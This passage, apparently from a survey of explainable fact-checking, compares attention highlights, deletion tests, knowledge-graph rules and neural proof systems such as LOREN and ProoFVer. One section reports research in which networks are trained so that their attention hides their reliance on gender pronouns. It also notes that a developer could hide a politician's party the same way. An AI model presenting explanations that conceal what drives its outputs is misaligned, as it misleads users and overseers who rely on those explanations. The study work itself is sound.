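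The experiment shows that attention often misses smaller sets, but not how far it is from finding the smallest one, because trying every possible set would take too long. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. It can be useful for studying thousands of predictions, but someone reading a single fact-check can't average out the noise.

### Networks trained to produce misleading weights

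Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They trained a network to produce weights as different as possible from the original network's, rather than picking new weights for finished predictions. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), these weights performed less reliably than normally learned weights, so Jain and Wallace had not proved that attention can't explain predictions. Their reply still doesn't show that any particular highlight is faithful.

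Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, were also unconvinced by experiments that altered attention weights after training. They point out that infinitely many sets of weights are possible, so it is no surprise that several give the same output, and that nobody using the network would ever see the altered ones. They therefore trained networks whose own weights are misleading.

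They first listed "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

```
penalty = −λ log(1 − a)
```

Here *a* is the share of attention on the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the listed words get no attention and 0.69λ when they get half, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 1. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model rely less on these words, or by lowering their attention while the model relies on them just as much.

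The table covers two of the tasks, with a recurrent network and λ = 0.1. The "words removed" column gives the accuracy of a network that never received the listed words.

| Task | Accuracy, words removed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on listed words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon? | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
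| Gender of the person in a biography | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |

In the gender task, the researchers derived the labels from the pronouns, so a network with perfect accuracy must be using the pronouns. The attention highlight would not show this.

To find out how, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero after training. The recurrent network still got over 99% of cases right, because information about the pronouns had already passed into the hidden states of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a simpler network, with no connections between words before the attention step, dropped to about 50%. Training had made its pronoun vectors larger, so even a small weight on them had contributed a lot. The word "closed" in the DeClarE example shows a milder form of this problem, since it contributed most to the sum without having the largest weight.

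However, in a sentiment task where the listed words made up the entire film review, the penalty lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT, a larger network that is pretrained on a lot of text and uses attention in every layer, stayed at about 90%.

The misleading highlights also misled people, though the study had only three graduate students as participants. They looked at 50 physician-or-surgeon predictions from each network and said whether gender had influenced each one. They said yes for 66% of the predictions from the ordinary network and for none from the network trained with the penalty. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary highlights averaged 3.00 and the misleading ones 2.67.

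These experiments show that a network can use a word even when the word's attention weight is low. They don't show that this happens in ordinary networks, since these were trained with a penalty that encouraged it. But ordinary training doesn't reward a network for making its attention weights match how much it uses each word either. A dishonest developer of a fact-checking system could train the model to put little attention on a politician's party while still using it, then show users highlights in which the party never appears.

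### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests change the text instead of the weights, so they work for highlights from any source. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark around two of them, using seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Then:

```
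comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlight)
sufficiency       = p(full text) − p(highlight alone)
```

Good highlights should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident. They should score low on sufficiency, despite its name, because the model should be almost as confident with those words alone.

Take the Halvik library again. The claim is that the library closed in 2019, and the evidence says that it opened in 1921 and has lent books every year since. The model predicts "refuted" because the two years differ. Suppose that it gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90, and that the claim stays in place while we delete parts of the evidence. With invented numbers, two possible highlights might score as follows:

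| Highlight | *p* without it | Comprehensiveness | *p* with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1921" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "has lent books every year since" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second highlight is the one a person would choose, and it fails both tests.

Both scores are useful because the same fact can appear more than once in the evidence. If another sentence also gave the year 1921, deleting one mention might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, even though the model still relies on "1921". A good sufficiency score with a poor comprehensiveness score suggests that the highlight marked the right text but missed a duplicate.

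Attention gives every word a weight, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues try the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results.

### Attention on FEVER

One of the seven datasets is FEVER, without its "not enough information" claims. The model combined BERT, a recurrent network and an attention layer, and reached an F1 of 0.87. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words by attention, by gradient, at random, and with LIME. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each word matters. The last column shows how well each ranking matches the evidence that people marked, with 1 as a perfect match.

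| Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for random words. Sufficiency was identical for both. This model's attention highlights therefore contained almost no information about which words the verdict depended on. LIME's much better scores show that such words existed and could be found.

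Attention also did slightly worse than random scores on plausibility, which measures how well the scores match the human evidence. On several other datasets in the benchmark, it matched the human evidence well. It also did better on faithfulness elsewhere, such as on film reviews, where its comprehensiveness was 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores.

The FEVER numbers are limited evidence because they come from one model, whose hidden states had been thoroughly mixed by BERT and a recurrent network before attention was applied. The result may not apply to dEFEND, which encodes each comment separately and puts weights on whole comments. The test also favours LIME, which learns from the model's behaviour on altered texts, the same behaviour the test measures.

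Critics of deletion tests usually object that they create unnatural inputs. The FEVER texts in this benchmark average 327 tokens (words or pieces of words), so keeping the top 1% leaves about three. Training included no Wikipedia fragments this short, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important text is missing. Researchers could retrain the model on shortened texts, but they would then be testing a different model.

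I think this objection casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the comparison between attention and random choice. Random deletion also produces strange text, and attention still scored almost the same as random deletion.

DeYoung and colleagues also tested a design that doesn't need attention highlights. One BERT network selects sentences, and a second predicts the verdict from those sentences alone. On FEVER this pair had an F1 of 0.88, slightly better than the attention model, and its selections overlapped heavily with the human-marked evidence. The second network can't have used a sentence it never received, so the selection is faithful to that extent. But the selection still wouldn't show whether the network had confused the opening of a library with its closure. The design also relied on human-marked evidence for training. A different selector, trained only on verdicts, reached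 0.72, but the text it chose had no overlap with the human evidence.

### Words, word pairs and phrase pairs

A verdict depends on how the evidence relates to the claim, which a list of important words doesn't show. Suppose a highlight correctly marks "2019" in the Halvik claim and "1921" in the evidence. The highlight would be the same whether the model compared the years or had learned to associate old dates, and recent dates in claims, with "refuted".

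Sun gives an example from FEVER about the Rodney King riots. The claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County". A highlight might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA", leaving the reader to work out which words the model connected. An explanation that links the two phrases about the county shows that connection, but not whether the model treated them as agreeing or conflicting.

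Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three kinds of highlight: single words, pairs of words with one from each text, and pairs of phrases. They produced each kind with three techniques:

- attention weights, taken from the most important attention head (set of weights) in the model's last layer;
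- Shapley values, which average how much the output changes when a word joins different subsets of the other words;
- integrated gradients, which add up a word's gradients as its input moves in small steps from a blank to the real word.

For the phrase pairs, they fed the word-pair scores into an algorithm that finds clusters of strongly linked words. They tested the highlights on FEVER and SNLI with two pretrained models, BERT and BART, which makes 12 comparisons between the three kinds of highlight. To keep the comparisons fair, they deleted the same number of words for each kind. They also counted how often the verdict changed, instead of measuring how far its probability fell.

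Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven. Sun and colleagues attribute this split to the extra words in a phrase, which make the kept text more meaningful but often don't affect the prediction. On FEVER, single words consistently beat random selection on sufficiency, but both kinds of pair struggled to do so.

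Attention did surprisingly well in Sun and colleagues' study. For BERT, it produced the single-word highlights with the best comprehensiveness, and single-word highlights from all three techniques beat random selection. This differs from the ERASER result on the same dataset. One study took attention weights from a separate layer on top of the model, and the other took them from inside BERT. Sun and colleagues also replaced words with the blank marker that BERT learns to fill in during pretraining, so their altered texts may have been closer to the text BERT was trained on. Either factor could explain the different results, but neither study tested this.

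The studies agree about plausibility. Every set of single-word highlights on FEVER matched human annotations less well than randomly selected words did. With BERT, attention scored 56.9% and random selection 63.1%. Phrase pairs scored higher, with 68.7% for attention, but random phrase pairs scored 67.5%.

The clearest advantage of pairs was in simulatability. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict BERT's verdicts, with or without the highlights in its input. Without them it had an F1 of 80.0 on FEVER. The table shows how many points each kind of highlight added:

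| Technique | Single words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Shapley values | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

With attention and integrated gradients, phrase pairs added more than twice as many points as single words when the highlights were marked within the text. When the researchers listed the highlights after the text instead, single words from attention added almost as many points as phrase pairs (4.4 versus 5.0). A second model's improvement shows only that the highlights carry information about the verdict, not what caused it.

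### Highlights in language models

Large language models may not use the supplied evidence at all. A model that learned a fact in training can answer from memory, and any highlight on the evidence would then be misleading.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested highlights against a known right answer, which deletion tests lack. They first asked a model a question without any context. For example, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answered Newport. They then supplied a passage stating that the headquarters are in Ankara. If the model now answered Ankara, it must have used the passage, so a good highlight should mark the passage and ideally the word "Ankara". Other versions used an irrelevant passage or two competing ones.

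The researchers tested five models, all small by current standards at up to 7 billion parameters, and four ways of making highlights. Three familiar methods were integrated gradients, attention from the most influential head in the last layer, and ablation, which blanks out one token at a time and measures the change in the output. The fourth, their own MechLight, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the competing one and displays that head's attention weights.

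They then measured how much the five largest highlight scores reduced the uncertainty about whether the model had used a contradicting passage or its memory. Last-layer attention and integrated gradients removed only about 9% of it. MechLight removed about 16.5%, and ablation removed about 20% in half of the cases, though its results varied a lot. With two competing passages, MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used.

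Last-layer attention was also the worst at finding the exact word the model had copied. With one contradicting passage, its score corresponds to ranking the right word about seventh, while MechLight's score corresponds to ranking it about third. When the methods failed, they often marked words such as "The", names close to the answer, or the question.

All four methods got worse as the passages got longer. Given two long passages, both attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, while ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one. Swapping the passages didn't remove this bias. In a fact-checking system that retrieves several documents, the order of the search results could therefore affect which source appears to have settled the verdict.

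Sun and colleagues were surprised that attention and integrated gradients revealed so little, because both had scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Good scores on these deletion tests evidently don't guarantee that a highlight shows something as basic as where the model got its answer. Sun and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this, though, because elsewhere they take the better results of ablation and MechLight as a sign that faithfulness and usefulness go together.

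MechLight's results suggest that attention weights can be informative if they come from the right head. Choosing a head by its effect on the answer ties the highlight to the prediction, which simply displaying the last layer's weights does not do. The link is still loose, because later layers can cancel what the chosen head contributed and its weights apply to vectors that combine information from several words.

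These numbers may not hold for fact-checking. In the test questions, the answer is a word that the model can copy from one passage. In fact-checking, the word "refuted" usually appears nowhere in the evidence, and the model has to combine the claim with the evidence to reach that verdict. Sun and colleagues leave to future work questions that draw on several passages and models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have adapted word-scoring methods to answers of more than one token, as Sun notes, but this means combining a separate set of scores for each token.

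Attention highlights also require access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell their models as an online service generally don't provide. Methods that work from the model's outputs are easier to apply. ContextCite, one such method described by Sun and colleagues, masks each sentence of the context in turn and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It doesn't score individual words and needs extra computation, but it directly tests how much the answer depends on each sentence.

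## How do rules mined from a knowledge graph explain a verdict?

A Horn rule shows how facts combine, because it states a conclusion and the conditions for it. A highlight can mark the two years in the Halvik example, but it doesn't show that the model compared them. Two of the ten systems that Kotonya and Toni compared offer Horn rules as explanations, and both apply them to a knowledge graph.

### From a claim to a triple

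Graphs such as DBpedia and YAGO, which take most of their facts from Wikipedia, store each fact as a triple. A claim has to take the same form before a program can compare it with the graph. "William Durant was the founder of Chevrolet" becomes:

```
foundedBy(Chevrolet, William Durant)
```

The relation comes first here, followed by its subject and object. If the graph contains this triple, looking it up settles the claim. Rules are for cases where the graph lacks the triple but has related facts.

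Both systems take a finished triple as input, so a person or another program must first work out that "Chevrolet" means the company and not Louis Chevrolet, and that "was the founder of" corresponds to the relation foundedBy.

### How a program finds rules

Here is a rule about citizenship, with the conclusion on the left and the conditions on the right:

```
citizenOf(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)
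```

A logic rule might be that if X was born in Z and Z is in Y, then X is a citizen of Y. People can write such rules by hand, but mining programs such as AMIE and RuDiK find them by trying many combinations of relations and keeping those that agree often enough with facts already in the graph.

Suppose that a small invented graph gives a birthplace, and the country it is in, for ten people:

| What the graph records about citizenship | People |
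|---|---|
| Citizen of the country of birth | 6 |
| Citizen of another country only | 1 |
| Nothing | 3 |

The rule makes ten predictions, six of which are in the graph. Its support is therefore 6, and its confidence, the share of its predictions found in the graph, is 6/10 = 0.6. This counts the predictions about the three people without a recorded citizenship as errors, although those predictions may be correct. AMIE can also leave such people out, which gives a confidence of 6/7, or about 0.86.

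Support can also be expressed as a share. If the graph records 12 citizenships, the rule accounts for 6/12 = 0.5 of them. This share can be tiny even for a very reliable rule. For example, "The mayor of a city is a citizen of its country" is nearly always right, but it accounts for few citizenships because few citizens are mayors.

RuDiK also mines negative rules, which conclude that a relation does not hold. One such rule is that a person born after a company's founding year did not found that company. This rule refutes the claim that Elon Musk founded Chevrolet because, according to the graph, Chevrolet was founded in 1911 and Musk was born in 1971. A program with only positive rules could fail to confirm this claim but not refute it.

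### ExFaKT

Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues (2019), in *ExFaKT*, used rules to break a claim that is hard to find in any source into facts that are easier to find. One of their examples is the claim that George Lucas influenced Christopher Nolan. The program has two rules:

```
influencedBy(X, Y) ← isDirector(X), directed(Y, Z), inspiredBy(X, Z)
inspiredBy(X, Z)   ← liked(X, Z), isArtist(X)
```

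It then works backwards from the claim:

1. It looks for the claim itself in the graph and in a collection of texts. Suppose it finds nothing.
2. It replaces the claim with the conditions of the influence rule: Nolan is a director, Lucas directed some film, and that film inspired Nolan.
3. The graph confirms that Nolan is a director. It also lists two films that Lucas directed, *Star Wars* and *American Graffiti*, so the program continues with one possible explanation for each.
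4. It searches the texts for a statement that *Star Wars* inspired Nolan. If it finds one, the explanation for that film is complete.
5. Text searches make mistakes, so it also applies the inspiration rule and looks for evidence that Nolan is an artist who liked *Star Wars*. It doesn't break down facts that are already in the graph.

The program stops after a set number of rewritings, five in most of the experiments. It prioritizes short explanations that need few rewritings and rely more on the graph than on text.

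Gad-Elrab and colleagues tested this on 300 true facts. Searching for direct statements found evidence for 25% of the facts in Wikipedia and 41% on the web. Adding rules and the graph raised these figures to 50% for Wikipedia and 90% for the web. Rules and the graph without any text found evidence for only 7%. The combination could, for example, support the claim that Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize, because the graph listed Miguel Ángel Asturias as a winner and Wikipedia described him as Guatemalan.

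To evaluate the explanations, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers a claim with one explanation and asked them to judge the claim from the explanation alone. Five workers judged each explanation.

| What the workers saw | Majority correctly accepted the claim | Majority found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement from Wikipedia | 87% | 90% |
| Direct statement from the web | 85% | 80% |
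| Rules, graph and Wikipedia | 64% | 63% |
| Rules, graph and web | 82% | 74% |
| Ordinary search results | 58% | 55% |

A single rule-based explanation was less convincing than a sentence stating the fact, but rule-based explanations existed for about twice as many claims. Workers took an average of 27 seconds to judge a claim with ExFaKT's explanations and 51 seconds with search results.

However, all 300 claims were true, so a worker who accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The test doesn't show whether workers would reject a false claim that came with a similar explanation. Workers' agreement about explanations that drew on the web was also barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.03 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

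The researchers had selected the rules for this test by hand and added to them. In another test, with about 100 unedited AMIE rules per relation, coverage rose from 20% to 35%, but the explanations were worse. Among claims with at least one explanation, 64% had one in the top five that led workers to the right judgment, compared with 84% for direct statements.

### Weighing rules for and against a claim

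ExFaKT looks for ways to derive a claim. *Explainable Fact Checking with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Ahmadi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also looks for ways to derive the claim's opposite, then decides between the two. In answer set programming, a programmer states a problem as rules, and a solver finds the sets of facts that the rules justify, called stable models. The probabilistic version gives the rules weights, so a stable model can break some of them.

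The system uses RuDiK to mine rules for and against the claim's relation. It then fills in the names from the claim and collects the graph facts that satisfy the rules' conditions. If no rule applies because a fact is missing, the system uses CredEye, a text classifier by Popat and colleagues, to estimate how likely that fact is to be true. For the Durant claim, a rule needed the fact that Chevrolet makes cars, which the graph lacked. CredEye gave it a probability of 0.57, which is above the system's threshold of 0.5 for accepting a fact.

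Next, the system turns each rule's support *s*, here a share between 0 and 1, into a weight. The solver adds up the weights of the rules that a model satisfies:

```
weight of a rule  = ln(s / (1 − s))
weight of a model = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)
probability       = weight of the model / total weight of all models
```

Suppose that one rule for a claim has support 0.8 and one rule against it has support 0.6, and that the facts satisfy the conditions of both. The rules' weights are 1.39 and 0.41. An unbreakable rule says that a claim can't be both true and false, which leaves three models:

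| The claim in this model | Weight of the model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | exp(1.39) = 4.0 | 0.62 |
| False | exp(0.41) = 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Undecided | exp(0) = 1.0 | 0.15 |

The most probable model contains the claim, so the verdict is "true".

The formula treats support as the chance that a rule is right. But Ahmadi and colleagues define it as a share of the examples used in mining, so a reliable rule that rarely applies would get a low or even negative weight. This problem appears in their own worked example, where the system concludes that Glen Cook wrote the novel *Cold Copper Tears*, partly because he wrote the next book in the series. The two rules behind this verdict have supports of 0.13 and 0.02, which the formula turns into weights of about −1.9 and −3.9. A negative weight counts against any model that satisfies the rule, so the verdict doesn't seem to follow from the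 published numbers.

#### Results

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the system on 2,400 claims about spouses, places of death, vice presidents and places of study. They first removed the true claims from DBpedia so that the system couldn't look them up. Its F-score (which combines precision and recall; 1 is best) averaged 0.81 with web evidence and 0.79 without it. KGM, a classifier that uses paths in the graph but gives no explanations, averaged 0.77.

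The results for places of death show more of what happened. Each cell gives the average number of correct, wrong and undecided verdicts per 100 claims:

| Method | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without weights | 1 / 0 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Weighted rules | 58 / 0 / 42 | 62 / 11 / 28 |
| Weighted rules and web evidence | 62 / 21 / 17 | 78 / 5 / 17 |
| KGM | 96 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 93 / 0 |

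Without weights, contradictory rules left nearly every claim undecided. KGM looks accurate on true claims because it accepted almost every claim. Web evidence helped with false claims, but for true claims it added four correct verdicts and 21 wrong ones.

These numbers measure the verdicts. Nobody rated the explanations, as Kotonya and Toni point out.

### The Michael White example

One of the claims in this test was that Michael White studied at the University of Texas at Austin. The system labeled it false and gave three reasons:

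- the university is Michael White's employer;
- the university is Michael White's occupation;
- Michael White studied at Abilene Christian University and Yale Divinity School.

None of these facts rules out the claim. People often work where they studied, and someone who attended two institutions may have attended a third. The second reason also relies on an incorrect triple, since a university isn't an occupation.

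RuDiK's method of choosing negative examples may explain these rules. A graph doesn't record where people did *not* study, so the program has to choose pairs that are probably false. It picks a person and a university that the graph links by some other relation but not by study. The graph must also list a different place of study for the person, or a different student for the university. This procedure selects for people who are employed by the university and studied elsewhere, so these traits are likely to turn up as rules. The researchers made the false test claims in the same way, so a rule that merely detects the procedure could do well in the test and badly on claims that people actually make.

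Other mined rules are stranger. Under one of the rules for Glen Cook's novel, a person is the author of a work if the work's running time is a smaller number than the year the person's career began. Another rule has the same conditions but the opposite conclusion, that the person is not the author. Its support is 0.38, compared with 0.04 for the first rule.

People also write some bad rules, but they may be better than rule mining at avoiding nonsense. Gad-Elrab and colleagues gave ten students 20 minutes of instruction and half an hour to write rules. The students wrote 96, of which the researchers judged 47 strong, 34 typical correlations and 15 invalid. "People are citizens of the country where they grew up" counted as a correlation, because it is useful for finding evidence but can't establish anyone's citizenship.

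### Did the rules produce the verdict?

The reasons in the Michael White example are poor, but a reader can see that, and the system did use them to reach its verdict. If a neural classifier had rejected the claim and another program had then searched the graph for rules, the same three reasons could have appeared without influencing the verdict.

Suppose a neural model accepts the claim that Sadiq Khan is a British citizen. A search for rules finds that Khan is mayor of London, that London is in the UK, and that mayors are usually citizens of the country their city is in. The claim follows from the rule and the facts, but testing whether the neural model relied on them would require changing its input. Deleting the mayor triple from the graph wouldn't affect the model's verdict, because the graph isn't part of that input. A system that derives the verdict from this rule alone would leave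 the claim undecided after the same deletion.

The surveys classify ExFaKT differently, probably because people can use it either to gather evidence or to reach a verdict. Kotonya and Toni mark the system by Ahmadi and colleagues, but not ExFaKT, as producing verdict and explanation together. Eldifrawi and colleagues place both among the systems that produce the justification first and derive the verdict from it. ExFaKT's main purpose is to help people who maintain a knowledge graph check proposed facts, and in that use its output is only evidence that a fact is derivable. But Gad-Elrab and colleagues also used it to build a simple automatic checker, which finds up to five explanations for a claim and five against, scores them by source and number of rewritings, and subtracts one average from the other.

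In that checker, the explanations do determine the result, but any single explanation explains only part of it. The checker averages the scores, so an additional weak argument for a claim can make the claim look less credible, and a reader who sees only the best argument couldn't tell that this had happened.

Something similar applies to Ahmadi and colleagues' system. A complete trace would include the rules on both sides and their weights, but the Michael White output lists only the winning rules, without weights. If a fact came from CredEye, the derivation also depends on a classifier, and the trace doesn't show why that classifier classified the fact as true. The full derivation is therefore "faithful by construction", given its inputs, but the part that a reader sees may not be.

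### Claims that don't fit and facts that are missing

Many claims are hard to write as a triple. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". Checking it requires a population, a time period, a way of measuring unemployment and a particular version of the statistics. Ordinary triples also have no dates, and Gad-Elrab and colleagues found that this often made ExFaKT fail on marriages and political offices. A person can have several spouses over a lifetime but usually only one at a time, and ExFaKT's rules couldn't express that.

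Language models have made it easier to check claims that depend on more than one triple. In *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning*, Hao and Wu (2025) have a model write a short program for each claim instead of relying on mined rules. For the claim that Agra Airport is in a country whose leader is not Narendra Modi, the program finds the airport's country, checks whether the graph lists Modi as its leader, and reverses the answer. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this method reached 86.8% accuracy on FactKG, a set of about 108,000 claims based on DBpedia. An earlier method, in which the same model judged claims from retrieved triples, reached 78.6%.

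The program computes the verdict, so it shows the reasoning more faithfully than a summary written afterwards would. However, the language model also chooses the best-fitting relation or triple during the search and matching steps, and the program doesn't show the reasons for those choices. For the three kinds of claim that Hao and Wu analyzed, between 48% and 63% of the errors came from correct programs whose lookups failed.

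*Extending First-Order Logic for Factual Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), also by Hao and Wu, adds comparisons and counts to the logic and includes a program that evaluates the resulting formulas. *Evergreen* (2026) checks claims that summarize many records, such as what most customers say in restaurant reviews. A language model writes a database query for each claim, and the system derives a minimal set of records to explain the verdict. Evergreen reached an F1 of 0.94, though on only 32 claims.

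Missing facts are a separate problem, because a more expressive logic doesn't add facts to the graph. A person may have an employer that the graph doesn't list. Kekatos and colleagues note that researchers nevertheless often treat a missing connection as evidence that a claim is false. Hao and Wu's 2025 system does this explicitly. If a search or match fails, the program stops and labels the claim refuted. The FactKG benchmark has no label for insufficient evidence, so it gives developers no reason to distinguish false claims from claims with missing evidence.

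Rules could handle this better than highlights do, because a rule with one unmet condition shows which fact is missing. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest using undecided claims to find gaps in the graph. A language model could also fill those gaps. *ROG* (2026) combines graph lookups with a language model's step-by-step reasoning to answer complex questions. But a reader can't check a step the model inferred in the way they can check a stored triple.

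### Mistakes in translation

A valid derivation is still misleading if a program mistranslated the claim and nobody noticed. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it stands up to closer scrutiny than a bare prediction does.

Translating triples or rules back into ordinary language can also introduce mistakes. Eldifrawi and colleagues observe that non-experts may find triples hard to read, and *Rule2Text* (2025) uses language models to put AMIE's rules into plain English. This helps only if the English version means the same as the rule. *ClaimPKG* (2025) has a language model write both a justification and a verdict from the triples it retrieves. Readers can still check the triples, but no rule connects them to the verdict, so the justification raises the same doubts as any other text by a language model.

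*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, reports that translations into logic are usually checked for whether the formula is well formed, and that checking whether it means the same as the sentence is an open challenge. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports substantial progress by comparing a language model's formula with one that a fixed grammatical procedure derives from the sentence. Its judgments were nearly perfect on tens of thousands of translations, but the sentences came from logic benchmarks, whose English is much more regular than a politician's. Kekatos and colleagues found no study of how often such translations go wrong in fact-checking, and propose measuring this error rate on existing fact-checking datasets, separately from the accuracy of the verdicts.

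## Does a proof produced by a neural model show how it reached its verdict?

Translating a claim into logic can change its meaning, so some systems, including LOREN and ProoFVer, reason over the claim's own words instead. Neither needs a knowledge graph to check a new claim. In both, a neural network compares phrases of the claim with the evidence, and logical rules connect the comparisons to a verdict. Only ProoFVer uses logic to compute the verdict, while LOREN uses it in training to make the network's answers more consistent. Vallayil and colleagues classify both as logic-based.

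### LOREN

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *LOREN*, wanted to show which part of a false claim is wrong. One of their examples is the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election:

1. Standard language tools split the claim into the phrases "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election".
2. LOREN generates questions that each phrase would answer, such as who won the election.
3. A second model answers the questions from the evidence, and LOREN puts each answer into the claim in place of the original phrase. For "won", the result is "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election".
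4. A network compares the claim with these altered sentences and with the evidence. It gives each phrase a verdict, and the whole claim another.

The rules say that a claim is supported if all its phrases are supported, refuted if at least one is refuted, and otherwise lacks enough information. LOREN works with probabilities, so the rules become:

```
P(claim supported)  = product of P(supported) over all phrases
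P(claim refuted)    = 1 − product of (1 − P(refuted)) over all phrases
P(not enough info)  = the remainder
```

With invented numbers, the phrase verdicts might be:

| Phrase | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| won | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| the 2020 election | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The claim is then supported with probability 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.04 and refuted with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.91. The explanation points to "won" as the error, and the altered sentence suggests a correction.

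FEVER has no verdicts for single phrases, so LOREN has to learn them from the labels of whole claims. Training penalizes the network when its verdict on a claim differs from the one the rules derive from the phrase verdicts. The best version was 81.1% accurate on FEVER's development set and 76.4% accurate on its test set. On the development set, the verdict derived by the rules matched the network's verdict on the claim 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues treat this agreement as a measure of faithfulness.

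However, the agreement could be high even if the phrases had little effect on the verdict. LOREN predicts the claim verdict with part of the network rather than computing it with the rules. That part uses the phrase verdicts and also vectors that represent the entire claim and evidence, so information can bypass the phrases. LOREN also uses the claim verdict to predict the phrase verdicts. For a new claim, it starts with random phrase verdicts, predicts a claim verdict, uses that to revise the phrase verdicts, and repeats the last two steps until the verdicts stop changing, usually after two or three rounds.

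Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the claim verdict barely needs the phrases:

- Without the logic penalty, agreement fell from 96% to 54%, but accuracy on the development set stayed at 81.1%.
- When the researchers hid the answers from step 3, LOREN could no longer tell which phrase was wrong, but its accuracy on whole claims dropped only a little. The network still had the evidence itself.
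- LOREN normally takes initial guesses about the phrases from a separate entailment model. When the researchers replaced these with equal probabilities during training, LOREN gave every phrase in a claim the same verdict, and agreement was still 97%.

In the last case, LOREN would refute "Donald Trump" and "the 2020 election" along with "won". This satisfies the rules, which require only one refuted phrase. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, where the labels are right and the rules hold but the concepts in between are wrong. Its example is a driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and still stops for both. More training data may not fix this, because the right and wrong concepts always lead to the same action.

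On 100 refuted claims that the researchers labeled by hand, LOREN with its normal training found the culprit phrases with precision and recall of about 76% each. Its phrase verdicts are therefore useful for finding what is wrong with a claim, but they are weak evidence of how the network reached its verdict.

### ProoFVer

In *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021), a language model writes a proof and a fixed procedure derives the verdict from it, so the verdict cannot bypass the proof. Each step replaces a phrase in the claim with one from the evidence and labels the replacement with a natural-logic operator, which specifies how their meanings are related.

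| Operator | How the evidence phrase relates to the claim phrase | Example (claim → evidence) | A claim that was "supported" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Same meaning | Prague Castle → Prague Castle | Supported |
| Forward entailment | More specific | soccer team → professional association football club | Supported |
| Reverse entailment | More general | *The Trial* → novel | Not enough information |
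| Negation | Exact opposite | is a short story → is not a short story | Refuted |
| Alternation | Incompatible, though both could be false | short story → novel | Refuted |
| Independence | None of the above | feeds → attracting | Not enough information |

The fixed procedure is a finite automaton with one state for each label. It starts at "supported" and moves from state to state as it processes the operators. The state where it stops is the verdict.

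One of Krishna and colleagues' examples is the claim that Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors a year. According to the evidence, the castle attracts that many.

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague Castle | Prague Castle | Equivalence | Supported |
| feeds | attracting | Independence | Not enough information |
| over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | Equivalence | Not enough information |
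| visitors annually | visitors annually | Equivalence | Not enough information |

The language model has to copy the claim's phrases in order and copy each replacement from the evidence, so a proof can't quote nonexistent evidence. It can still contain a wrong operator, which the automaton will apply. For the false claim that the series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", the model marked two negations. The second cancelled the first, so the automaton returned "supported", which confirms that the verdict comes from the operators.

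#### Accuracy, robustness and human study

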